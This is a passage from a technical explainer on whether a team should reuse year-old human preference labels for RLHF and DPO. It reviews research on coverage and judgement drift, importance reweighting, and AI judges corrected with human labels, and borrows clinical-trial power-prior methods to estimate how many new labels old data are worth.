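Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal model whose probabilities match people's preferences exactly. If people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, this model makes A three times as probable as B. The researchers argue that the best training answers are those most like the ideal model's, and they estimate this similarity by checking which source ranks answers more as people do.

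To make this practical, they assume that each source assigns a higher probability to its own answers than to the other source's. Under this assumption, each source agrees with people's preferences exactly as often as its own answers win. The assumption held fairly well for the policies, which assigned the higher probability to their own answers in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

New answers won 62% of the pairs for the original Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which fits the first-round results. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, and on-policy data then worked better. The test failed once, after Zephyr had a round of training on its own answers. Its new answers won 58% of the pairs, yet off-policy data improved it by 8.5 points and on-policy data by only 5.5. The researchers attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's new answers, but the test is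 supposed to measure that quality.

Adding two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, brings the total to 15 starting points, and the test picked the better data in 14. A fixed rule of using on-policy data for Llama-3 and off-policy data for the other four models would also have been right 14 times, because the better choice changed from round to round only for Zephyr. With another training method, SLiC-HF, the test was right in eight cases out of nine. In the remaining case, it favoured on-policy data for a version of Llama-3 whose win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

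The result also depends on the judge and the old dataset, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so the same model can be in different stages for two datasets. A reward model trained on the team's old labels may misjudge the new answers, which is the problem the audit is meant to detect. Human judges avoid this, but repeating the test at full size would take 8,000 labels and cost $16,000. A smaller version with 300 prompts, each with one new answer and one old answer, would cost $600. It could estimate the share to within about six points, enough to tell 62% or 40% from an even split.

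The new answers would probably win, since the team's current model should be better than last year's. If they lost on some kind of prompt, such as medical questions, the old comparisons on that subject would be worth reusing before the team bought new ones.

### When another model's answers are better

On-policy comparisons contain only answers that the policy can already write. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly describes online preference training as mainly reshaping a model's existing behaviour. If the policy almost never writes a good answer to a certain kind of question, annotators will usually have to choose between two bad ones.

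For DPO, the quality of the preferred answers is especially important. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula for the policy that DPO is aiming for:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × (w / l)^(1/β)

Here w is the answer's share of the preferred answers in the dataset, l is its share of the rejected ones, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moves away from the starting model. The sign ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to one. Suppose β is 1 and an answer has a starting probability of 5%. If it makes up 6% of the preferred answers and 3% of the rejected ones, its probability doubles to 10% before rescaling.

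If the rejected answers all come from the starting model, l equals the starting probability. When β is 1, l and the starting probability cancel, and the trained policy reproduces the preferred answers. In practice β is usually between 0.03 and 0.1, which magnifies the differences between w and l, but the policy still learns from the answers in the dataset. According to another result in the paper, DPO does not change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. This holds only approximately for real neural networks, because they generalize from one answer to similar ones, but it helps explain why coverage drift hurts.

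Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of preferred answers matters by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. When they always rejected the worst answer and varied the preferred one, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 25.8% with poor preferred answers to 36.5% with the best. When they always preferred the best answer and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

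The team's old comparisons reward the better of two answers from last year's model. If today's model already writes better answers than those, the formula suggests that DPO may pull it back towards them. A reward model trained on the same labels can still be useful, because it learns what made one answer better and can score today's answers.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, an early study of the question, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used existing labels in this way. They found that policies generally learned better when they produced new answers during training, especially if the starting model rarely gave the best ones. These new answers required no new human labels.

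Answers from a much stronger model can make up for being off-policy. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on answers written by Qwen2.5-72B. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with little earlier fine-tuning learned considerably more from Qwen's answers than from its own, but two more thoroughly trained models did not. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.9% with Qwen's answers and 48.1% with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemma-2-9B reached 65.8% with Qwen's answers and 68.4% with its own.

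Answers from a strong model are not always good training data. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on answers from Athene-70B, another large model, Gemma's win rate was 57.2%, 11 points lower than when it was trained on its own answers. They suggest that a well-trained policy has trouble learning from text it would be very unlikely to write. On a measure of how typical an answer is of the policy, Gemma's own answers scored 0.91 and Qwen's scored 0.54.

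They therefore combined the two sources within a single answer, with Qwen writing the first few words and the smaller model finishing. With openings of two to eight tokens (words or parts of words), the answers scored higher with the reward model and remained nearly as typical of the policy, at 0.90. Gemma's win rate rose to 71.9% and Llama-3's to 50.6%. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best training settings for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy runs. The method makes better use of a labelling budget but still requires one, because it produces new answers that need new labels.

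### Mixing old and new

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that whether on-policy or off-policy data works better depends on the task. Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a large reward model to label both kinds of answers. On-policy data gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, while off-policy data did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. These categories are small parts of an 805-prompt test, so the three-point differences could easily be due to chance.

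Overall, the two sources were almost equal, at 27.3% for on-policy data and 27.9% for off-policy data. Sun and colleagues had found a large on-policy advantage for a very similar model, using answers from the same public dataset and the same benchmark. The labelling models and training settings differed, and either could explain the different results. The size of any one of these effects may therefore not apply to a team's own model.

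An equal mix of on-policy and off-policy data scored 29.4%, higher than either alone, with the same total number of comparisons in every run. The gain was larger for Tulu 3, where the mix scored 20.6%, on-policy data 15.2% and off-policy data 14.2%. If this held for human labels, a team could replace half of its new comparisons with existing ones and get a better model.

Pan and colleagues found that even a small share of fresh data helped, mainly when the old data were good. With high-quality preferred answers in the old data, making 10% of the comparisons on-policy raised Tulu 3's win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. With low-quality preferred answers, 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. But with the high-quality old data, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

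For the team, 10% would mean about 4,400 new comparisons alongside its 40,000 old ones. But the old data in these experiments came from other models, and a reward model had checked its quality. Last year's answers from the team's own model are probably less varied than UltraFeedback's and may not be good enough to count as high-quality data for today's model.

### Annotators whose tastes never change

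Experiments with simulated annotators test only coverage drift, because a simulated annotator such as PairRM labels old and new comparisons by the same standard. Sun and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels with PairRM's so that both datasets would reflect the same preferences. The "old" labels in their experiment were therefore as up to date as the new ones.

The team's labels are a year old. If the team finds judgement drift in its audit, the old comparisons will be less useful than these experiments suggest. Training on the old data first and the new data second might reduce the effect of drift, because the model would learn from the new labels last, but none of these experiments tests that.

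A simulator also has one consistent set of preferences, whereas annotators differ from one another and may have no settled view. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to carry over to people because their simulator is far larger than the models they trained, which makes its choices sufficiently complex. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover annotator fatigue, new guidelines or a change of vendor. The simulator also judged the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well even if people would have disagreed. The other experiments reduce this risk by using a different model as the final judge, but none uses human judges.

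Evidence from real annotators is older and harder to interpret. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reports that crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with fresh comparisons from successive versions of the policy over models trained on a fixed dataset. But the fresh dataset was about 20% larger, and the newer models also had better training settings. To address both problems, Anthropic compared two datasets of equal size. One held about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 that used the best of several sampled answers, and 15,000 from the updated policies.

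Equal sizes rule out size as the cause of a difference between the two runs, but people labelled the new answers later than the old ones, so a difference could still come from the answers, the annotators or both. To separate these causes, today's annotators would also have to relabel the old comparisons, as in the first step of the team's audit.

Meta used both old and new data for Llama 2. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mix as it added weekly batches of new labels. This shows that Meta thought the public comparisons were still useful, but not how much they helped.

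## Getting more from existing datasets before buying

Meta kept its old comparisons unchanged. A team could instead discard its old data and label a completely new set. Several options between these two cost less than a new set, and the right one depends on what the audit found.

| Option | New human labels needed | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out or reverse doubtful labels | A sample to guide the filter | Mistakes, and judgement drift if the sample is recent |
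| Reweight the comparisons | None | Coverage drift, if some old answers resemble the current policy's |
| Relabel old comparisons | One per comparison | Judgement drift |
| Keep the prompts and generate new answers | One per comparison | Both kinds of drift |
| Let an AI judge label and have people correct it | A random sample, plus the hard cases | Judgement drift on old answers, both kinds on new ones |

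### Filtering with a small set of careful labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered comparisons from more than 40 public sources to train reward models. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the comparisons. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons brought almost no improvement. Combining the popular public datasets gave an average score of 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

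Curation worked much better. The researchers repeated the first four steps eight times, then applied the fifth to the rest of the data.

1. People carefully label a small set of comparisons.
2. Several language models label a larger set, with up to eight similar human-labelled examples to guide each decision.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the AI labels and test it on the human ones.
4. They look for more comparisons like those the reward model got wrong and label them next.
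5. They train a second reward model on the human labels alone. A public label stays in the dataset if this model agrees with it and either the main reward model or the AI judges do too.

Over the eight rounds, the average benchmark score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 without curation and from 71.0 to 79.0 with it. The score reached 83.0 when the researchers also reversed the rejected labels and put them back. Filtering by AI judges and a reward model without human guidance raised it only to about 74. A Llama model trained against the best new reward model also scored higher, averaging 40.9 on four tests, compared with 34.4 when trained against the better of two earlier reward models.

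People verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and possibly far fewer, since nine months at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week comes to only about 80,000 to 120,000. In one experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had written criteria for each comparison, search engines and AI assistants. A team with a small budget may therefore do better with fewer, more careful labels.

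The team should expect smaller gains than these, because its 40,000 labels came from people and probably contain fewer mistakes than a huge collection of mostly machine-made data. The Skywork annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they could not decide. This suits benchmarks with clear right answers, but it could leave a reward model with few close pairs to learn from, and a better policy tends to produce close pairs.

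A filter also needs recent labels to catch judgement drift, because a reward model trained on last year's labels would reproduce last year's standards. The audit supplies 600 recent labels on old comparisons, and a set this small can be useful. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, on 500 labelled comparisons and used it to label 50,000 more. Training on the probe's labels produced better policies than training directly on the 500.

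On HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the probe matched 57% to 62% of the labels. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling, because two annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But under the audit's formula, a perfect model would match about 75% of the labels at that level of agreement, so the probe is still well below the ceiling. The team could use a probe to pick out old comparisons worth relabelling, but shouldn't let it overrule individual human labels.

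### Reweighting old comparisons

Reweighting keeps every old label but makes some count more than others. An importance weight is the probability of an answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a comparison, the ratios for the two answers are multiplied:

w = [new probability of A / old probability of A] × [new probability of B / old probability of B]

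Suppose last year's model gave terse answers 80% of the time and thorough ones 20%, while today's model gives them 40% and 60% of the time. The ratios are

terse answer: 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5
thorough answer: 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

A comparison of two thorough answers gets a weight of 9, one thorough and one terse answer get 1.5, and two terse answers get 0.25. These weights give the old data the same mix of answers as comparisons from today's policy. The formula doesn't include the annotators' choices because it is based on the assumption that people would choose the same way today. Importance weights therefore correct for coverage drift but not judgement drift. To address judgement drift, a team might give older labels less weight.

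Ackermann and colleagues use these weights in off-policy corrected reward modelling, which targets the error that even unlimited labels on old answers may not remove. For example, people might prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, while the reward model can learn only a straight line. If most of last year's answers had 50 to 250 words, the line slopes upwards, so longer answers get higher scores. Training against this reward model then pushes the policy towards 500-word answers, which the line scores too highly. A million more labels on last year's answers would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope would still be upward.

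Weights help by making the few old answers longer than 300 words count for more, until the fitted line slopes downwards over the lengths the policy now writes. A reward model that could learn the true curve would not need the weights if the old data included enough long answers. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so the problem is milder for them.

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples, reweighted the old comparisons to match its answers, refitted the reward model and continued training. They did this in two or three stages and collected no new labels. At each stage they also changed the training penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from its latest version instead of the original. For a small model trained to summarize posts, the win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with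 62.9% under standard training, averaged over three runs. They used a large reward model to supply the labels and judge the results.

Most of this gain may come from changing the penalty rather than from the weights. In a separate comparison with one run per variant, standard training reached 59.6%, changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Results for the full method varied by two or three points between runs, so the remaining difference could be partly chance. The weights were also almost equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The theory behind reweighting is sound, but these experiments provide little evidence that it helps much with real language models.

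### When the weights are too uneven

Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights because the raw ones vary enormously for long answers. If every token in a 200-token answer becomes 2% more probable, the answer's ratio is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If every token becomes 2% less probable, the ratio is about 0.018. A few comparisons can then dominate the reward model's training. Flattening prevents this but brings back some of the error the weights were meant to remove.

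A standard formula gives the effective sample size, here roughly the number of comparisons from the current policy that would be as informative as the weighted old ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the team's prompts followed the terse-and-thorough example, its 40,000 comparisons would count as about 10,000, or only about 2,000 if today's model gave thorough answers 95% of the time. When the count falls to a few hundred, reweighting is hardly worth the trouble, because the team could buy that many new labels for less than $1,000.

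The formula cannot detect missing answers. If last year's model never wrote a certain kind of answer, the old comparisons contain no examples of it to weight more heavily. The team also needs last year's model or a record of the probability it gave each answer, which rules out many public datasets.

### New answers and old reward models

Generating new answers to old prompts directly addresses missing answers and avoids having to collect prompts. The Skywork researchers tried it and gave up because it cost too much for millions of comparisons. For the team, generating the answers would be cheap, and labels would be the main expense. After its audit, the team could afford labels for 8,800 of its 40,000 prompts, or fewer if it also wants second labels. It should first check that the old prompts still resemble what users ask.

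Coverage drift makes a reward model trained on the old comparisons unreliable for scoring the new answers, even though its scores would be free. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer use for old reward models. Each old reward model defines a policy that is best by its own scores, and these policies help write the answers that people will label. The method estimates how often each policy's answers beat the current policy's and favours the policy that does best. A bad reward model wastes some labels on poor answers, but its scores never replace people's judgements.

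The method relies on a mathematical result that when training penalizes moving away from the starting model, a policy that people rate highly must also give reasonable probability to the best possible policy's answers. The guarantee is loose because one constant in it grows roughly as e^(2R/β), where R is the range of possible scores and β is the strength of the penalty. With a range of 1 and a β of 0.1, the constant is about 485 million. The result supports choosing a helper policy by its win rate but doesn't show how many labels this would save. Huang and colleagues tested the method by training T5, an older and smaller language model, to summarize text.

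### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

An AI judge is cheap, but its preferences differ from people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human choices in a public set of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons.

How often an AI judge agrees with existing labels depends heavily on who made them. In Galatolo and Beloucif's tests, the open model Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of GPT-4's labels in the Nectar dataset and 71% in UltraFeedback. It matched only 47% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, where guessing would give 50%. High agreement with another AI's labels is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge's choices match what people prefer.

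A small random sample of human labels can correct the judge's average error. Suppose the judge labels 8,000 comparisons of a terse and a thorough answer and picks the thorough one 64% of the time. In a random 400 of those comparisons, people pick the thorough answer 55% of the time and the judge picks it 65% of the time. The judge overstates the preference by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 64 − 10 = 54%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes this approach, called prediction-powered inference, and a refined version that adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. The sample has to be random, or the correction may not apply to the other comparisons.

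The adjustment matters because a poor judge can add more noise than it removes. If the two kinds of answer win about equally often and the judge's labels cost nothing, the simple correction is more precise than human labels alone only when the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. With the best adjustment, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction

saving = (2 × agreement − 1)²

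A judge that agrees with human labels 68% of the time saves about 13% of the labels, so 400 human labels are as useful as about 460 would be without the judge. Saving half the labels would require 85% agreement, which may be impossible when people disagree among themselves. If two annotators agree 68% of the time, even a perfect judge would match only about 80% of their labels, which would save 36%.

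Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of correcting it can save more than half the human labels. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The limit does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, such as when a frontier model assesses a small one. It also applies to evaluating a model, not to training a reward model, so it does not show that AI labels can replace at most half of a training set.

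Some human labels are necessary no matter how many labels the judge provides. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between expensive true labels and cheaper judgements about which of two AI-generated labels is closer to the truth. Without a meaningful share of true labels, their estimate can settle on the wrong value no matter how much other data they add. Whether the cheaper judgements are worth buying depends on how much information they provide for their price.

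### When selection brings a judge's bias back

A judge that is unbiased on average over a random sample can still be biased on the comparisons a team chooses to have labelled. Suppose it overrates long answers by 10 points on medical questions and underrates them by 10 points on coding questions. These errors cancel in a sample that is half medical and half coding. If the team makes medical questions 80% of the next batch because it considers them more informative, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points overall.

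Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, take this into account when they choose comparisons. They treat the judge's preference as the human preference plus a deviation, and look for comparisons that help to tell the two apart. With one unknown number for each, the useful information in a batch is

A − C² / D

where A is the batch's apparent information about human preferences, D is its information about the judge's deviation, and C measures how much the two overlap. If A is 10, D is 8 and C is 6, only 5.5 of the 10 units are useful.

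Researchers tested a selection method that allows for bias in AI judges, using 17 judges and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They measured how far the resulting policy fell short of one based on a reward model fitted to separate human labels. The shortfall was 29.1% smaller than with the same method without the allowance for bias. But the reward models predicted human choices about equally well, with accuracy of 58.27% with the allowance, 58.21% without it and 58.22% with random selection.

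The method also needs a lot of data up front. Du and colleagues learned the judges' deviations from 8,575 comparisons with both human and AI labels, which they did not count in the budget. At $2 each, the human labels would cost the team $17,150, almost everything it has left after the audit. The team could instead run the judge on its old comparisons, but it would then be counting any judgement drift as judge bias. With too few past comparisons, the method can do worse than the simpler design. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, the two did about equally well with a similar number of past comparisons, and the method did better with twice as many.

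Correcting a known bias with a rule is risky too. AI judges often favour longer answers, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting for this helped only when length was unrelated to quality. On Nectar, where the reference rankings also favour detailed answers, the correction reduced the share of the two best answers that were found from 58% to 52%. The team would need human labels to know whether length is related to quality in its own data.

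### Sending the hard cases to people

*RLTHF* has an AI judge label everything and uses people only where the judge is likely to be wrong. A reward model trained on the judge's labels helps find those cases.

1. The judge labels all the comparisons, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model supports the judge's label.
3. Where support is strong, they keep the label, after people have checked a tiny sample of these.
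4. Where the reward model strongly favours the other answer, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
5. People label comparisons from the uncertain region next to the reversed ones. The researchers then retrain the reward model on these and the trusted labels, and repeat.

On the paper's conversation and summary datasets, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. For 40,000 comparisons, that would mean buying 2,400 to 2,800 labels, costing $4,800 to $5,600. The saving is much larger than the 13% calculated above because the method uses the judge's labels for easy comparisons and human labels only for the rest.

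The method assumes that the judge is roughly right about the easy comparisons. The small judges that did no better than chance on HH-RLHF would not meet this assumption, and a reward model trained on their labels could not rank comparisons usefully. The team could use its own old labels instead of the judge's, but the method would then find labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset. If people's standards had changed consistently, the old labels would still agree with one another, and the reward model's scores would match them. If judgement has drifted, the team should therefore start with an AI judge that is given today's guidelines and examples of today's labels. It should also measure the judge's accuracy on a separate random sample of human labels, because the comparisons the method sends to people are unusually hard and would make the judge look worse than it is.

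## What the old data are worth and how many labels to buy

Filtering, reweighting and relabelling can improve an old dataset. The team also needs to know how many old labels are worth one new label, so that it can work out how many new labels it can do without. Medical statisticians need the same kind of ratio when they add patients from a finished trial to a new one, and in a simple case they can calculate it with a short formula.

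### Historical controls in clinical trials

A drug trial usually compares a new drug with a standard treatment, which is given to a control group. If an earlier trial gave 200 people the same treatment, their results could replace part of the new control group. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) reviews methods for doing this, which go back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Stuart Pocock. This kind of borrowing is most attractive when patients are hard to recruit, as in trials for rare diseases or trials with children.

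Pocock set six conditions for using historical controls. The earlier patients should have had the same treatment, come from a recent study with the same eligibility rules, been assessed the same way, and resembled the new patients in important characteristics. The same organization should have run both studies, with largely the same investigators. Finally, there should be no other reason to expect different results. For preference labels, the equivalents are the same instructions, similar prompts and answers, the same labelling form, and the same vendor with many of the same annotators. The team's old comparisons fail at least one of these conditions, because last year's model wrote the answers.

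Applied strictly, the conditions lead to a yes or a no. The power prior allows something in between. A prior describes which values were plausible before the new data arrived, and Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, a tutorial on borrowing, give this one as

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^w × initial prior

The likelihood is the probability of the old data under each possible value of the unknown quantity, and w is a number between 0 and 1. When w is 0, the old data are ignored, and when w is 1, each old observation counts as much as a new one. The effective sample size of n₀ old observations is approximately w × n₀, so at w = 0.25 the team's 40,000 labels count as about 10,000. Chen and colleagues warn that careless borrowing can bias a trial's result and make an ineffective drug look effective more often, so the choice of w matters.

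### The exchange rate for one proportion

Suppose the team wants to know how often people today prefer a thorough answer to a terse one. It has n₀ old labels and buys n new ones. A single label has variance s², which is 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided and less otherwise. The old labels also have a bias b, the difference between the rate that unlimited old labels would give and the true rate today.

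The share in the new labels has an expected squared error of s²/n. For the old labels it is s²/n₀ + b², because more old labels would reduce the first part but not the second. Under a power prior with little other information, the combined estimate is

(n × new share + w × n₀ × old share) / (n + w × n₀)

The error is smallest when each share counts in inverse proportion to its own squared error, so that

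w × n₀ / n = (s²/n) / (s²/n₀ + b²)

Solving for w gives the best weight:

w = 1 / (1 + n₀ × b²/s²)

Multiplying by n₀ gives the number of new labels the old data are worth, A:

A = 1 / (1/n₀ + b²/s²)

The combined estimate then has an expected squared error of s²/(n + A), the same as if the team had bought A more labels and not used the old ones.

The table applies this to 40,000 old labels with s² = 0.25. The last column gives the number of new labels needed for a typical error of one percentage point, counting both chance and bias. Without old data, that takes 2,500 labels, or $5,000.

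| Bias of the old labels | Best weight | Worth in new labels | New labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.06 | 2,350 | 150 |
| 2 points | 0.015 | 615 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 100 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 0.0006 | 25 | 2,475 |

A bias of one point, which few people would notice in practice, removes 94% of the old dataset's value. At five points, the dataset saves the team about $200.

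A larger old dataset would not help much, because A can never exceed s²/b². At a bias of five points, that limit is 100 new labels. The first 1,000 of the team's 40,000 old labels are already worth 91 new ones, and the other 39,000 add only nine.

Pooling everything at full weight can be worse than discarding the old data. The formulas above imply that pooling beats discarding only if the bias is smaller than

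s × √(1/n + 1/n₀)

With the 8,800 new labels the team can still afford after its audit, pooling in the old data reduces the typical error only if the old data's bias is below about 0.6 points. The new labels alone have a typical error of 0.53 points. Pooling increases this to 0.85 points if the bias is one point, and to 4.1 if the bias is five points.

### The cost of measuring the bias

The best weight depends on the bias b, which the team doesn't know. The team could estimate it by comparing the old share with the share in a new random sample, but measuring it to within one point takes about 2,500 new labels, or nearly 2,700 after allowing for chance variation in the old labels. With that many new labels, the team can measure today's share to within one point without the old data.

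Pooling at full weight helps only when the bias is smaller than s × √(1/n + 1/n₀). This threshold is also the standard error of the difference between the old and new shares, so any bias small enough for pooling to help is too small for the data to detect reliably.

On a question like this, a few hundred new labels can be enough to show that the old data are nearly worthless, but not to establish that they are valuable. In the audit example, 130 of 600 verdicts moved to the longer answer and 62 to the shorter one, a net shift of 11 points with an interval of roughly 7 to 16. Across that range, the 40,000 old labels are worth between about 10 and 50 new ones for estimating how often people prefer longer answers. If the share in 600 new labels differed from the old share by only two points, the bias could be anything from −2 to 6 points, and the old labels could be worth as few as 70 new ones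 or as many as 40,000.

Trial statisticians have developed priors that borrow less from old data when new data conflict with them, and Chen and colleagues describe several. A normalized power prior estimates w along with everything else. A commensurate prior centres the new value on the old one and estimates how closely the two should agree. A robust prior mixes a prior based on the old data with a very vague one, and the vague one gets more weight when the new data conflict with the old.

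*A Bayesian Hybrid Design with Borrowing from Historical Study* (Lu, Toso and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for early cancer trials that is easier to follow because its formulas can be worked out directly. It limits borrowing from old data in three ways. A cap limits how much the old data can count in total, so that 200 earlier patients might count as at most 40. A gate stops all borrowing if the old and new response rates differ by more than a chosen amount. If the difference is smaller than that, a weight reduces borrowing as the two rates move apart. One version picks the weight that makes the new results most probable given the old ones.

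In their example, 30% of 200 earlier patients responded to treatment, and the new control group has 40 patients. If 30% of the new group also respond, the weight is 1. If 40% respond, it falls to between 0.19 and 0.31, depending on the initial prior, and if 50% respond, to between 0.03 and 0.04. With the cap, the earlier data therefore add 40 patients' worth of information when the response rates match, and roughly 8 to 12 patients' worth when they differ by ten percentage points.

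However, the weight depends on the observed gap, and with 40 patients that gap is mostly noise. If the true response rate had risen to 40%, the new group would still show 30% or less about one time in eight. In those trials the new results would be misleadingly low, and the scheme would often borrow heavily from old data that were also too low, by ten points.

A robust prior has a similar weakness, because it protects well against large conflicts between old and new labels but much less against moderate ones. Suppose 60% of the team's old labels favoured thorough answers. The team gives an 80% chance that today's share is close to that, typically within a point, and a 20% chance that it could be anything. If the team then buys 400 new labels and 50% of them favour thorough answers, the estimate is 50.5%, so the old labels have almost no influence. But if 55% do, the estimate is 58.9%, because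 a five-point gap is only two standard errors with 400 labels and, under this prior, is probably due to chance. If opinion really has moved to 55%, that estimate is almost four points too high.

Any large saving on a single proportion must therefore come from knowledge outside the comparison. If the team has records from several earlier datasets, it can see how much such shares usually change in a year. A meta-analytic prior uses this kind of information by estimating the spread between past studies and weighting the old data accordingly. A single old dataset contains no information about that spread, so a team that has only one must rely on judgement. It might reason that a shift of more than a percentage point or two would be surprising because neither the guidelines nor the vendor has changed. This may well be right, but the reliability of the saving depends on it.

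The team can make a smaller saving without assuming anything about the bias. It can rejudge a random sample of old comparisons and apply prediction-powered inference, the correction method for AI judges, with last year's labels in place of the judge's. If old and new verdicts agree 68% of the time, the earlier formula shows that the team needs 13% fewer new labels, about 2,200 instead of 2,500. This method estimates what people today think of last year's answers, so it handles judgement drift but not coverage drift.

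### Why a reward model can gain more

A reward model has to learn far more than one proportion. People may prefer thorough answers about medicine and brief ones about coding, and dislike jokes in one setting but not another. Old labels are worth more when there are many quantities to estimate, for two reasons.

The first is that bias matters less when chance errors are large. Suppose the 40,000 old labels divide equally among 50 topics, and the team wants to know the share preferring thorough answers in each. A topic has only 800 old labels, and its share of any new purchase is small too. If the team estimates d quantities separately and b is the typical size of the bias in each, the old data are worth, in total,

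A = 1 / (1/n₀ + b²/(d × s²))

| Typical bias | One quantity | 50 quantities | 500 quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,350 | 30,300 | 38,800 |
| 3 points | 280 | 10,300 | 31,100 |
| 5 points | 100 | 4,400 | 22,200 |
| 10 points | 25 | 1,200 | 9,500 |

At a bias of five points, the same dataset is worth 100 new labels for estimating one overall share and 4,400 for estimating 50 separate shares. It is worth more in the second case because the task is harder. Measuring 50 shares to within one point each would take 125,000 new labels, and rough information is useful when there is little other information.

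The second reason is that comparing many quantities shows how large the biases typically are. Suppose the team buys 100 new labels on each of 50 topics, 5,000 in all. The gap between the old and new shares on any one topic has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the team can't measure a three-point bias there. But it can average the squared gaps over all 50 topics. Chance alone would make this average about 28, and typical biases of three points would raise it to about 37, with a standard error of about 7. If the team observes 37, it can't be sure that there is any bias, but it can be fairly confident that the typical bias is no more than about five points. According to the table, the old data are then worth at least 4,400 labels, and the team doesn't need to know the bias on any particular topic. If opinion has shifted by the same amount everywhere, the team can also estimate that shift to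 within about 0.75 points and subtract it.

Some topics may have drifted much more than others. Ohigashi and colleagues describe a model for trials that draw on several historical sources, each with its own bias. Its "horseshoe" prior pulls small biases strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged. With each topic treated as a source, that would suit a team whose guidelines changed on self-harm and little else. The review also recommends reporting how much an analysis borrows from each source, because a large total amount of borrowing may come entirely from the few sources that match the new data.

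Nobody knows what value of d would describe a real reward model. The model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, but they are not independent, and most of what it has learned comes from earlier training on text. The formula also leaves out some of the ways the model applies what it learns on one topic to others. For example, a reward model might learn from old labels that people dislike factual errors and apply this to every topic, even if those labels are a poor guide to how long answers should be.

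The formula also uses squared error, which can understate the harm from a consistent bias because training magnifies that bias. A small error in favour of long answers on all 50 topics can make the policy write longer and longer, whereas random errors across the topics partly cancel out. The larger figures in the table are therefore safest to use where the biases differ from topic to topic.

### Pooling several rounds of labels

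Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, directly compared keeping old labels with discarding them. They trained a small language model of 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled the answers in place of people. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and then trained the policy against it. They ran most variants eight times with different random seeds.

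They compared three training sets for the reward model:

- the latest round's comparisons only
- all the comparisons from every round so far
- a sample from every round, the same size as one round

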